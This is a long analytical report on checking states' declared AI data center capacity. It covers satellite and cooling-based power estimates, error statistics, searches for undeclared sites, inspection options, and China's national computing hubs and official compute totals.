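Epoch AI made a much larger error at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. It applied its cooling-tower model to one building and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which blow air over closed pipes and remove far less heat per fan than a tower that evaporates water.

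Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building's IT power at 369 MW. The original figure was about four times as high, or about three times if it referred to facility power.

The building's size revealed this mistake, but smaller errors are harder to notice. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) still put each building at around a gigawatt and warned that this estimate was more speculative than most. The current figure implies roughly 440 to 520 MW of facility power, about half as much. Epoch AI no longer lists the cooling model among its methods for the site.

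Some uncertainty remains. The regional grid operator planned for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026, whereas Epoch AI expects the first two buildings to reach only 737 MW of IT power, in early 2027. Epoch AI acknowledges that the two figures are not fully consistent. If each site's entry stated the type of cooling, as the fields suggested earlier would require, a rival could at least avoid starting with the wrong model.

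The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard building, which has no obvious fans to count but can still hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. An analyst has to estimate its capacity from substations, backup generators, permits or the company's statements, and the estimate would be weaker in a country with few public records. A state could copy the design to make its sites harder to measure, though Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as racks grow denser.

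### Comparing estimates with company figures

Epoch AI compared estimates from six sources for the facility power of each Stargate building at Abilene. Some were direct reports of capacity, and others came from the cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, with the highest 37 percent above the lowest. Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy.

At a peak PUE of 1.4, 147 MW of facility power corresponds to 105 MW of IT power. In September 2026, Oracle said that six buildings had 618 MW, which Epoch AI calculated as 103 MW each, 2 percent lower. This agreement is weaker evidence that the outside estimate was accurate because Crusoe had already reported 103 MW per building and company reports were among the original sources. An analyst who had only the source that gave 190 MW would have overestimated the capacity by about 30 percent.

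Colossus 2 is a better test because two groups estimated its size before SpaceX's filing appeared. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site by August 22, 2025. It estimated their cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 GB200 processors. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers on September 8 and also estimated 200 MW. SpaceX reported about 110,000 processors and 210 MW in the filing. The closeness of the estimates is encouraging, although they weren't blind, since Elon Musk had been posting about the site.

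The accuracy of the estimates depends on what SpaceX meant by "compute power". If the term meant all IT power, the 200 MW estimate from the chillers was 95 percent of the company's figure. If it meant only server power, as Epoch AI believes, total IT power was 239 MW and the estimate was 84 percent of that.

The same ambiguity affects the larger figures from June 2026. Epoch AI calculated about 850 MW of IT power from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the power supply, and considered both consistent with the 830 MW or more in SpaceX's filing. But if the filing refers to servers, the matching IT power is 946 MW and the cooling estimate was about 10 percent too low, which is still well within the usual error.

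Colossus 2 was also close to a test of a false declaration. In January 2026, Musk said that the site had reached 1 GW. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI's satellite image suggested only about 350 MW of cooling. Even if that estimate was too low by a factor of two, the equipment could have removed only 700 MW of heat. Epoch AI counted only 239 MW of IT power as operating at the time, because new cooling equipment was still under construction.

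The claim was wrong only briefly because the site grew so fast. By June it had an estimated 946 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI has since raised the figure to 1,246 MW. An entry therefore needs a date for the capacity, so that a rival state can compare it with an image from the same week.

### Equal power, unequal computing

Even a perfect estimate of IT power would leave the computing capacity uncertain. The Google sites at Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs (East) each have an estimated 237 MW, but their computing capacities differ widely. Omaha has 199,000 H100e, Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* gives 101,000, and its *Google Council Bluffs (East)* gave 339,000 in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Google Lincoln* estimates 198,000 H100e from 141 MW, which is almost exactly Omaha's capacity with 60 percent of the power.

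Chinese chips widen the range of computing capacity per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 81,000 H100e from 170 MW for a site in Inner Mongolia. The table also includes Stargate Abilene and another Huawei site, at Wuhu in eastern China.

| Site | IT power | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Wuhu | 197 MW | 53,000 H100e | 269 |
| Google Papillion | 237 MW | 101,000 H100e | 426 |
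| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 476 |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 H100e | 840 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,237 |
| Google Lincoln | 141 MW | 198,000 H100e | 1,404 |
| Google Council Bluffs (East), August 2026 | 237 MW | 339,000 H100e | 1,430 |

A declared site of 100 MW could have the equivalent of about 27,000 to 143,000 H100 chips, depending on which chips it uses. Most of the ratios of computing power to megawatts behind this range are estimates, because Epoch AI had to assume which chips many of the sites contain.

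The three operating buildings at Omaha each have 79 MW, but Epoch AI estimates their computing capacity at about 40,000, 48,000 and 111,000 H100e because they opened at different times. It projects about 400,000 H100e for a fifth building, also with 79 MW, in 2028. If Google replaced the first building's chips with those assumed for the third, the first building's computing capacity would nearly triple, but its cooling towers might look the same.

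Epoch AI's revisions also show how much an estimate of computing capacity depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI cut its estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e on November 6, 2026, according to its *AI data centers updates*. It had assumed that every AI chip there was a Huawei Ascend 910C, and now assumes that most are a mix of other Huawei chips and Nvidia's H20, a chip made weaker to satisfy American export controls. The estimate of computing capacity fell by 45 percent, while the estimate of power fell by 1 percent. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry listed the first two buildings at 108,000 H100e in August and now lists them at 88,000, with no change in power.

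Cooling equipment also can't show how full a building is. At Horinger, Epoch AI reduces the buildings' reported chip capacity by about a quarter because reported rack occupancy in the area was 76 percent. A rival would need to make this adjustment when checking a declaration of installed chips, but not one of rated load. It can therefore check declared IT power with some confidence, but to check declared H100e it would need evidence of what is inside, such as purchase records or a count during a visit.

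### Testing a declaration

Suppose a state declares 100 MW of IT power for a site, and a rival estimates 150 MW. The rival needs to know how often a gap this large would appear if the declaration were honest. It can get a rough answer from Epoch AI's figures if the errors at different sites are independent and log-normal. Log-normal here means that the logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the true value follows a bell curve centered on zero, so an estimate of twice the true value is as likely as an estimate of half.

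In a bell curve, 80 percent of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the center. If 80 percent of estimates are within a factor of 1.4, the standard deviation of the logarithm is:

σ = ln 1.4 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 0.263

An estimate that is 1.5 times too high is ln 1.5 ÷ 0.263 ≈ 1.54 standard deviations above the center. About 6 percent of honest sites would appear at least that large. For an estimate twice the true value, the distance is 2.64 standard deviations and the share is about 0.4 percent. The same calculation shows how often a rival would notice an understatement:

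| True capacity ÷ declared capacity | Chance of appearing at least 1.5 times declared size | Chance of appearing at least twice declared size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 6% | 0.4% |
| 1.3 | 29% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 14% |
| 2 | 86% | 50% |
| 3 | More than 99% | 94% |

If a rival questioned every site that appeared to have at least 1.5 times its declared capacity, it would catch most of the sites whose true capacity was double the declared figure. But if 99 sites, the number now in Epoch AI's database, were all honest, it would wrongly question about six of them. Raising the threshold to 2 times would reduce the chance of any false alarm among them to about one in three, but the rival would then miss half of the sites with double their declared capacity.

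If five of the 99 sites had double their declared capacity, a rival using a threshold of 1.5 would expect to question about four of them, along with about six honest sites. More than half of the sites it questioned would be honest, even though it would have caught most of the cheating.

This method can't reliably detect smaller understatements. If a state declared a 230 MW site as 200 MW, the site would appear to be at least 1.5 times its declared size about 16 percent of the time, which isn't far above the rate for an accurately declared site. A rival therefore could not use cooling estimates to enforce a strict ceiling of 200 MW.

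A different kind of evidence would help. An estimate from another picture of the same fans would mostly repeat the original error, but one from the substations might not. If the fan and substation estimates were equally accurate and had independent errors, averaging them on a logarithmic scale would lower the false-alarm rate at the 1.5 threshold from 6 percent to about 1.4 percent.

The bell curve also makes very large errors look rarer than they are. With these numbers, an estimate would be three times too high at about one site in 70,000. Epoch AI has covered only about a hundred sites and made an error of roughly that size in Wisconsin, although it noticed that the result was implausible. The true rate of twofold errors is probably above 0.4 percent, especially where analysts don't know the type of cooling.

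### Adding up a country's sites

States may care more about a rival's total capacity than about any one building, and the total can be easier to estimate. Consider a country with 25 sites of 100 MW each. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, so part of the error cancels when the analyst adds them. If the errors are independent, the estimated total will be within about 7 percent of the true 2,500 MW 80 percent of the time, compared with a factor of 1.4 for one site. (The analyst would first have to correct a bias of about 3.5 percent, because log-normal overestimates add more megawatts than underestimates subtract.)

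Comparing totals can therefore expose lies too small to detect at any single site. Suppose the country declared only 80 MW for each of its 25 sites. The rival's estimate for any one site would be at least 1.5 times the declared size only 24 percent of the time. But the declared total would be 2,000 MW and the rival's estimate of the total would probably be near 2,500 MW, a gap too large for independent errors to explain.

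Real sites vary in size, so their errors cancel less completely. The five largest in Epoch AI's database account for 28 percent of its 15.7 GW of IT power. If all 99 sites were the same size, the standard error of the total would be about 2.7 percent. With the five largest at their estimated sizes and the rest equal, it is still only about 4 percent.

The assumption of independence matters much more. If part of the error is common to every site, the relative error of the total for sites of equal size is approximately:

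√(shared error² + individual error² ÷ number of sites)

Adding sites reduces only the part of the error that is specific to each site. If half of the variance in the estimates came from a mistake shared across sites, the 80 percent range for the country with 25 sites would be a factor of about 1.27 in either direction. The apparent gap of 500 MW might then easily be the analyst's error.

Epoch AI assigns 79 MW to each of Google's six buildings at Omaha and Papillion. If that figure is wrong for their shared design, it is wrong in the same direction for all six. The same would be true of any company that built one design many times.

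A wrong assumption about chips can cause an even larger error. Suppose the analyst credits all 25 sites with 1,200 H100e per megawatt, but they contain older chips with 480. The estimated national total would be 3 million H100e instead of 1.2 million, and it would remain 2.5 times too high however many sites the analyst measured. Epoch AI's November revisions are a small example. Epoch had assumed that Horinger and Wuhu contained only the Ascend 910C, and it lowered its estimates for both on the same day, from a combined 186,000 H100e to 134,000, although part of the cut at Horinger came from a lower estimate of power.

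### What a mismatch should trigger

Many sites that look suspicious will have been declared honestly, so a rival that finds a mismatch should first ask the host about it. It could ask whether the declared number is IT power or facility power, whether it describes installed equipment or what the building could support, what type of cooling the site uses, and how many cooling units are spare. Knowing the type of cooling would have prevented the Wisconsin error. The number of spare towers might explain the gap at Omaha, and a definition of "compute power" would settle the ambiguity at Colossus 2. The parties could agree to reply within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, so that a host couldn't delay while it altered the site.

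If the answer doesn't explain the gap, the rival should obtain new images and look for evidence that doesn't depend on the cooling. For example, it could compare the cooling with the substations and generators. The Federation of American Scientists likewise sees satellite images as one of several methods for monitoring future agreements. If the host said that three of seven towers were spares, the rival could also check several images to see how often all seven were running. Frequent use of all seven would only hint that the explanation was wrong, because operators sometimes run every fan slowly to save electricity.

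A visit should come last, when a large gap remains after the reply and the new images. Inspectors might be able to check power capacity without entering the data halls, by reading the rating plates on the chillers, cooling towers and main transformers, most of which stand outdoors, and asking to see the electrical design. A meter reading would be less useful, because sites usually draw less than their capacity. A site with 150 MW of capacity could easily be drawing 100 MW on the day of the visit, which would seem to confirm a false declaration of 100 MW.

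A dispute about computing capacity would require more access. Inspectors would have to look at the racks and count at least a sample of them, or compare serial numbers with purchase records. Companies would have stronger reasons to object to this. The parties would need to agree on inspection rights in advance, because a list that rivals check only from outside gives nobody permission to enter. If the host refused a visit, the rival could mark the site's entry on the list as disputed and use its own higher estimate for planning.

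## Could a large data center be left off the list?

A rival can check a declared site by looking at the location given in its entry. To find an omitted site, it has to search the whole country, and it can't look closely at every building.

At $15 per square kilometer, the low end of commercial prices, sharp images of the 25 square kilometers around a declared site would cost $375. Covering a country of 9.6 million square kilometers once, roughly the size of China or the United States, would cost $144 million, and the images would soon be out of date. Free images would be too coarse to tell a data center from a warehouse. A major government could afford the sharper images, but its analysts or software would still have to sort through a very large number of buildings.

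Sorting also produces false alarms. Suppose a country has a million large buildings, 20 of which are undeclared AI data centers. If software flags all 20, along with one in every thousand of the other buildings, analysts would have about 1,020 candidates, and only about 2 percent of them would be undeclared data centers.

A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, which is partly why the IAEA takes years to judge whether a nuclear declaration is complete. Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state has omitted a large site. If the rival's search would find such a site half the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 11 percent. If the search would find one 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 2 percent.

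### How much open research finds

Epoch AI usually has a lead before it starts looking for a data center. Most of its leads come from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts. It found Amazon and Microsoft sites in the New Albany Business Park in Ohio by accident, while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center. When a search of satellite images fails, it uses AI tools to look for permits and other documents, which often contain a precise address. A state that meant to leave a site off its list would probably not publicize it, so a rival might have far fewer leads.

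As noted earlier, Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (90 percent range: 30 to 79). The estimate, dated December 3, 2026, compares the capacity at the covered sites with a world total based on Epoch AI's records of chip sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and others. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives both numbers for March 31, 2026:

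5.2 million H100e at covered sites ÷ 20.2 million H100e worldwide ≈ 26%

The result is a share of computing capacity, not the share of AI data centers that Epoch AI has found or the chance that it would find any particular one.

| Date | Sites covered | Estimated share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 15% |
| March 2026 | Not given with the estimate | 26% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
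| December 2026 | 99 | 46% |

404 Media quoted the first estimate when the database was new and, as Epoch AI wrote at the time, covered only American sites. The September figures come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The share tripled in about a year, mainly because Epoch AI researched more sites, although some very large ones also opened. From September to December, Epoch AI added 13 sites, but the share rose by only 2 percentage points. The added sites may have been smaller, and the world total was also growing.

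Most of the missing capacity is therefore probably at sites that Epoch AI hasn't researched rather than at hidden ones. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest data centers and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024. According to Princeton University's *451 Research Data Center Knowledge Base*, a commercial database lists more than 13,000 data centers of all kinds in 130 countries. Their owners aren't hiding them, but someone would have to work out which ones hold AI chips.

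A rough comparison of electricity also suggests that Epoch AI's database is missing much of the world's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and other overhead. The 99 sites in the database have 20.4 GW of facility power, or 68 percent of that. Chipmakers have sold many more chips since then, so the true share is probably lower.

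The coverage estimate can't rule out a hidden site. An undeclared site full of Nvidia chips would be part of the missing 54 percent, along with ordinary sites that nobody has examined. If its chips came from a maker outside the sales records, the site would not affect the estimate. The estimate also covers the whole world, while most of the sites in the database are American, so coverage of a particular rival could be much lower.

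### Where detection starts to fail

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten argued that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as data centers get smaller. They divided the enforcement of an agreement that would restrict AI development into three tasks: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding existing chips outside those sites.

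The size of a site matters little for monitored chips, because inspectors know where the chips are and can have the power shut off if they remain unsure what the chips are doing. New chips pass through a supply chain with few companies. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. States could track chips from those companies or, in the worst case, halt production. Existing chips that aren't monitored are harder to find at smaller sites, which have fewer distinctive features and resemble a larger number of ordinary buildings.

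| Computing capacity | Approximate power | Typical outdoor cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for a building of about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Air-conditioning units common on commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals pay less attention to finding hidden sites than to monitoring known chips, and two of the eight they reviewed include no measures for finding them. They point out that if states tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. With a list but no chip tracking, states would have to keep searching, because a state could fill an undeclared building with new chips in any later year.

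Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW limit for reliable satellite detection, roughly 10,000 H100e, comes from a test of Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), software that recognizes data centers. They report that the software found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which had 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

These results are consistent with a limit of 10 MW but don't establish one. The largest site the software missed had 3.2 MW, and the sample had none between that and 10 MW, so the limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how many larger sites the test included. If there were only ten, software that misses a quarter of such sites would still have about a 6 percent chance of finding them all. If there were 100, finding them all would be strong evidence that the software misses no more than about 3 percent.

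The paper gives no false-alarm rate, so nobody can calculate from it how many ordinary buildings the software would flag in a national search. The test could measure success only on data centers that were already known, and sites that a government wants to omit may be harder to recognize.

Their argument from cooling equipment is better evidence. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and in the United States 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of large towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building would therefore be unusual. However, 3 percent of a million smaller buildings is 30,000, although most of those would have much smaller towers. Some AI sites, such as Abilene, have no towers.

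Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis, and that more effort or a government's intelligence agencies might find smaller sites. The figure is best treated as a scale at which a first attempt worked. Even a search that found every data center above that size probably would not show which ones belonged on the list. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds.

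Whether 10 MW corresponds to 10,000 H100e also depends on the chips. By Epoch AI's latest figures, 10 MW supports about 11,800 H100e at Colossus 2 and an estimated 4,800 at Huawei's Horinger site. A rival that could find every site above 10 MW would therefore miss more computing capacity at smaller sites in a country whose chips deliver more computing per watt.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide and say they have not studied the question enough. With chips like those at Colossus 2, 100,000 H100e would need about 84 MW. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser judge underwater sites less likely than underground or disguised ones, and easiest to detect during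 construction and maintenance. Scher and Thiergart note that methods for detecting underground construction already exist. Even so, a rival could not entirely dismiss the possibility of underwater or underground sites.

### Counting chips and listening to workers

A rival can use sales records to estimate how much computing capacity it has yet to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures probably count H100 equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI gives the same total in that unit. Of the rest, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these too, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

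The bound is loose, because a million H100e is about the capacity of the whole Stargate campus in Abilene. The calculation also assumes that a chip with a known owner can't be at a hidden site, but a company could report its purchases accurately and still put the chips in a data center that its government never declared.

Even so, concentrated ownership helps in checking for omissions. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If the United States declared its sites, those five companies' records would cover most of the chips, although a rival might not be able to see the records.

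Suppose sales records indicate that a country has acquired 2 million H100e, and its declared sites hold 1.7 million. The other 300,000 might be in storage, out of service or spread across sites below the reporting threshold. They could also fill an undeclared data center of about 250 MW, if the chips were like those at Colossus 2. A 10 percent error in the sales total could account for 200,000 of the 300,000, so the gap would justify questions but not an accusation.

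People who have worked at a site can tell a rival where it is. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews relatively simple, and both have precedents in other fields. They think whistleblower programs could start without new technology, but they are unsure how well the programs would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Intelligence agencies may be able to work without the other state's consent, but third parties would have trouble verifying the agencies' reports.

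The number of workers can greatly affect the chance that one of them reports an undeclared site. If each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 63 percent with 1,000 workers and 5 percent with 50. A government would presumably choose loyal staff for such a site, so the real chances could be much lower. Whistleblowers are probably most useful for finding large sites, which are also the easiest to find by other means.

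### Inspecting a suspected site

Once a rival has a location, from a tip or an unexplained building in an image, it can examine that place as closely as it would a declared site. It should first try to rule out ordinary explanations with other evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining images with electricity records, since a building that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of power, and one that looks unusual may use an ordinary amount. In the earlier example, if electricity records eliminated 98 percent of the false alarms and none of the real sites, the 1,020 candidates would fall to about 40, half of them real. But the rival would need the utility's cooperation, which a suspected state might well refuse to allow.

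Pictures and electricity records may still leave doubt about whether a building contains AI chips, so the rival may have to ask to go inside. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include challenge inspections, in which one party can demand to visit a place it suspects. The inspectors' work would be easier than in a dispute over a declared site's computing capacity, because they would only need to establish whether the building holds enough AI chips to belong on the list. They could often do that without counting every rack.

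States have been reluctant to use or accept this kind of inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, whether or not the site is declared, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The CFE Treaty let hosts refuse some challenge inspections. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear nonproliferation, or make the refusal itself a violation. Neither rule would apply to a voluntary list, because a state that refused a visit would not be breaking a commitment.

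If states did agree to such inspections, they would probably limit the number, because a rival could otherwise use them to look around factories and military bases. With a limit, it becomes important to narrow the candidates first. With five inspections a year, a rival that chose at random from the original 1,020 candidates would have about a 9 percent chance of visiting at least one undeclared data center. If it chose from the 40 that remained after checking electricity records, the chance would be about 98 percent. Both figures are for a country that omitted 20 sites. If the country omitted only one, the shorter list would contain about 21 candidates, and the chance of finding the site in a year would be 24 percent.

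## How visible are China's national computing hubs?

A rival looking for large data centers in China could start with the areas the Chinese government has designated for them. In February 2022 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a plan to move computing work from the crowded eastern provinces to regions with more spare electricity. The plan designated eight regions as computing hubs and, within them, ten clusters where companies should concentrate their data centers. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) maps the clusters and lists some of the companies that have invested there.

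| Hub | Clusters | Some of the investors |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Alibaba, China Telecom |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Huawei, ByteDance |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | China Unicom, Baidu |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | China Mobile, China Telecom |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Huawei, several state banks |
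| Guizhou | Gui'an | Huawei, Tencent |
| Gansu | Qingyang | China Mobile |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Tencent, Amazon Web Services |

According to the state broadcaster's report *视频丨算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (CCTV News, 2026), the places that need computing are short of electricity, and those with electricity have too little computing. The plan therefore sends slower work west and keeps urgent work in the east. For example, a company can train a model for weeks in Inner Mongolia but may want to answer customers' questions from somewhere closer. Horinger has cold air and cheap wind power, and Gui'an has hydropower and a mild climate. Some clusters are not far inland, such as Zhangjiakou, whose data reaches Beijing in less than 2 milliseconds.

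The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, proposed the plan in 2021, and the National Data Administration, which opened in October 2023, now coordinates much of it. Each hub has its own leading group, sometimes under a senior provincial official. State telecom operators and private companies are among the largest investors. The plan has strong political support. People's Daily's *全国一体化算力网怎么建* (2026) notes that the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues it, and Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* describes central guidelines from October 2026 that call for a single national computing network.

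### What the official totals measure

The investment figures for the eight hubs are old. Hanso, citing the head of the National Data Administration, reports that direct investment had passed 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) by June 2024 and had drawn in more than 200 billion yuan altogether. Tencent alone spent 79.2 billion yuan on capital investment in 2025, according to a newspaper interview with one of its executives (杨 2026, *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂*). Not all of that went into data centers, but the comparison suggests that the 2024 total is a poor guide to current investment.

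Figures for computing capacity are more recent. Officials give them in petaflops (PFLOPS, 10¹⁵ operations per second) or exaflops (EFLOPS, 10¹⁸).

| Date | Official total | What it counts | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 280 EFLOPS | All computing, 32-bit | No simple conversion |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | AI computing, 16-bit | 1.6 million H100e |
| End of July 2026 | 2,450 EFLOPS | AI computing, 16-bit | 2.5 million H100e |
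| End of September 2026 | 2,592 EFLOPS | AI computing, format not given | 2.6 million H100e if 16-bit |

The first figure comes from the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), and the second from its next annual report, which CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) summarizes in English. Between the two reports, the agency changed both the number format and the kind of computing it counted, so the almost sixfold increase does not measure how much China's capacity grew in a year. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026) specifies that the newer total is in 16-bit operations, which the English summary leaves out. One H100 counts for about 0.07 PFLOPS in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and about 0.99 PFLOPS in the 16-bit arithmetic used for AI.

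The last column divides each 16-bit total by 0.99 PFLOPS. For July 2026, the figure in 高 and 向 (2026), in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*, gives:

2.45 × 10²¹ ÷ 0.99 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.5 million H100e

This conversion is rough because H100e depends on 8-bit performance. Most AI chips, including the H100, perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but some don't. Nvidia also advertises a doubled rate for calculations in which half the numbers are zero. If some operators reported that rate, the official total would count their chips twice. The totals also don't show whether a chip was running, idle or still waiting for a customer.

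The September total, reported in UDN's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026), came from an industry ministry official, not the data agency. He said it was 146 percent higher than a year earlier, which implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. China's AI computing grew by half in the last three months of 2025 if both agencies count the same way, but it is at least as likely that they count differently.

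### Independent estimates

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the best public estimate from outside the government, adding up chips by how Chinese users obtained them.

| Source of chips | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 H100e | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 H100e | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 H100e | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
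| Chips abroad that Chinese users reach remotely | 1,026,000 H100e | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million H100e | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The last category covers chips in other countries, so it can't be compared with the official total. The other three sum to about 1.8 million H100e inside China, slightly more than the 1.6 million derived from the official figure for the end of 2025. The two methods have little in common, so this is some evidence that the official number is roughly the right size. It is only a rough check, because Chinese operators might not report smuggled chips to their government, and without those chips ChinaTalk's figure would be about 1.4 million, below the official one.

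ChinaTalk also commissioned a second estimate, based on how much computing Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. It came to nearly the same total of 2.8 million H100e, and the two authors compared results only after finishing. Because the ranges are so wide, some of that agreement must be luck. ChinaTalk says it is confident only to within a factor of ten. The estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of a single criminal case.

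Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, cited earlier in the discussion of hidden sites, is lower. They used Epoch AI's data to estimate that China has 1.12 million H100e. ChinaTalk's numbers for legal imports and Huawei chips alone add up to 1.16 million, so smuggled chips and those from China's smaller chipmakers may account for most of the difference between the two estimates.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend AI chips at 805,000, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips, with combined computing power of about 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

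Between the end of 2025 and July 2026, the official total rose by 860 EFLOPS, or roughly 870,000 H100e. That is surprisingly fast, almost as much in seven months as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make all year. Other Chinese chipmakers, imports and chips made in 2025 but installed later could account for the difference. The government may also have started counting facilities that it had missed before. A rival comparing successive declarations would want to know how much of the increase came from this change in counting, because it would raise the total without adding any chips.

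The research firm IDC and Inspur, a Chinese server maker, projected that China's intelligent computing power would reach 2,576.5 EFLOPS in 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. The official total had passed that figure by September.

H100e also measures only the chips' theoretical performance. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall short of their rating in practice because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. H100e may also understate the usefulness of Nvidia's H20, which China bought in large numbers. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, but ChinaTalk thinks its fast memory may make it better than an H100 at running trained models.

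### How close is the official list to a declaration?

The list of hubs and clusters narrows a search considerably. Sharp images of all of Inner Mongolia, which covers about 1.18 million square kilometers, would cost about $18 million at $15 per square kilometer. An analyst who knows the name of the Horinger cluster can instead start with a planned district near Hohhot, the regional capital.

But a cluster is an area for development, and the national list doesn't name the buildings, chips or users in it. The only thing a rival can check is whether the area has any data centers. Companies and local media often publish more. The table compares the list with an ITHome report, *全球运营商最大单体智算中心扩容工程*, on two buildings that China Mobile, a state telecom operator, finished at Horinger in 2026.

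| Field | National list | Report on the two buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Hub and cluster | Horinger New Area, buildings B25 and B27 |
| Size | None | About 44,500 m² of floor space |
| IT power | None | 120 MW |
| Computing capacity | None for single sites | 20,100 PFLOPS, of which 16,700 for AI |
| Operator | None | China Mobile |
| Users | None | 90 percent of capacity for Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei |

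This would make a respectable entry if it included coordinates and a definition of users. If the 16,700 PFLOPS are 16-bit operations, the buildings have about 140 H100e per megawatt, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's site in the same district. Some of the power may be for ordinary servers or for chips that China Mobile has not yet installed.

The national list also doesn't show everywhere that AI computing takes place. By July 2026, more than 85 percent of the official total was in the eight hubs and three newer zones that combine computing with power supply. The rest could be as much as 370,000 H100e, over four times the estimated capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. Neither Xinjiang nor Tibet was on the original list, but Hanso reports that a state organization in Xinjiang had 37 data centers there in 2025 and was building ten more. The Chongqing Municipal Government's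 *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) encourages companies to build clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips in Xinjiang for use from Chongqing. Provinces also designate their own hubs, such as the one at Jiujiang in the southeast that 张 and 徐 (2026) describe.

Beijing drew up the list to steer construction and never promised that it would be complete, so its gaps are not concealment. The list also gives much less detail about what is inside the hubs than the authorities have. Jiangsu, one of the provinces in the Yangtze River Delta, had 284 operating data centers at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026).

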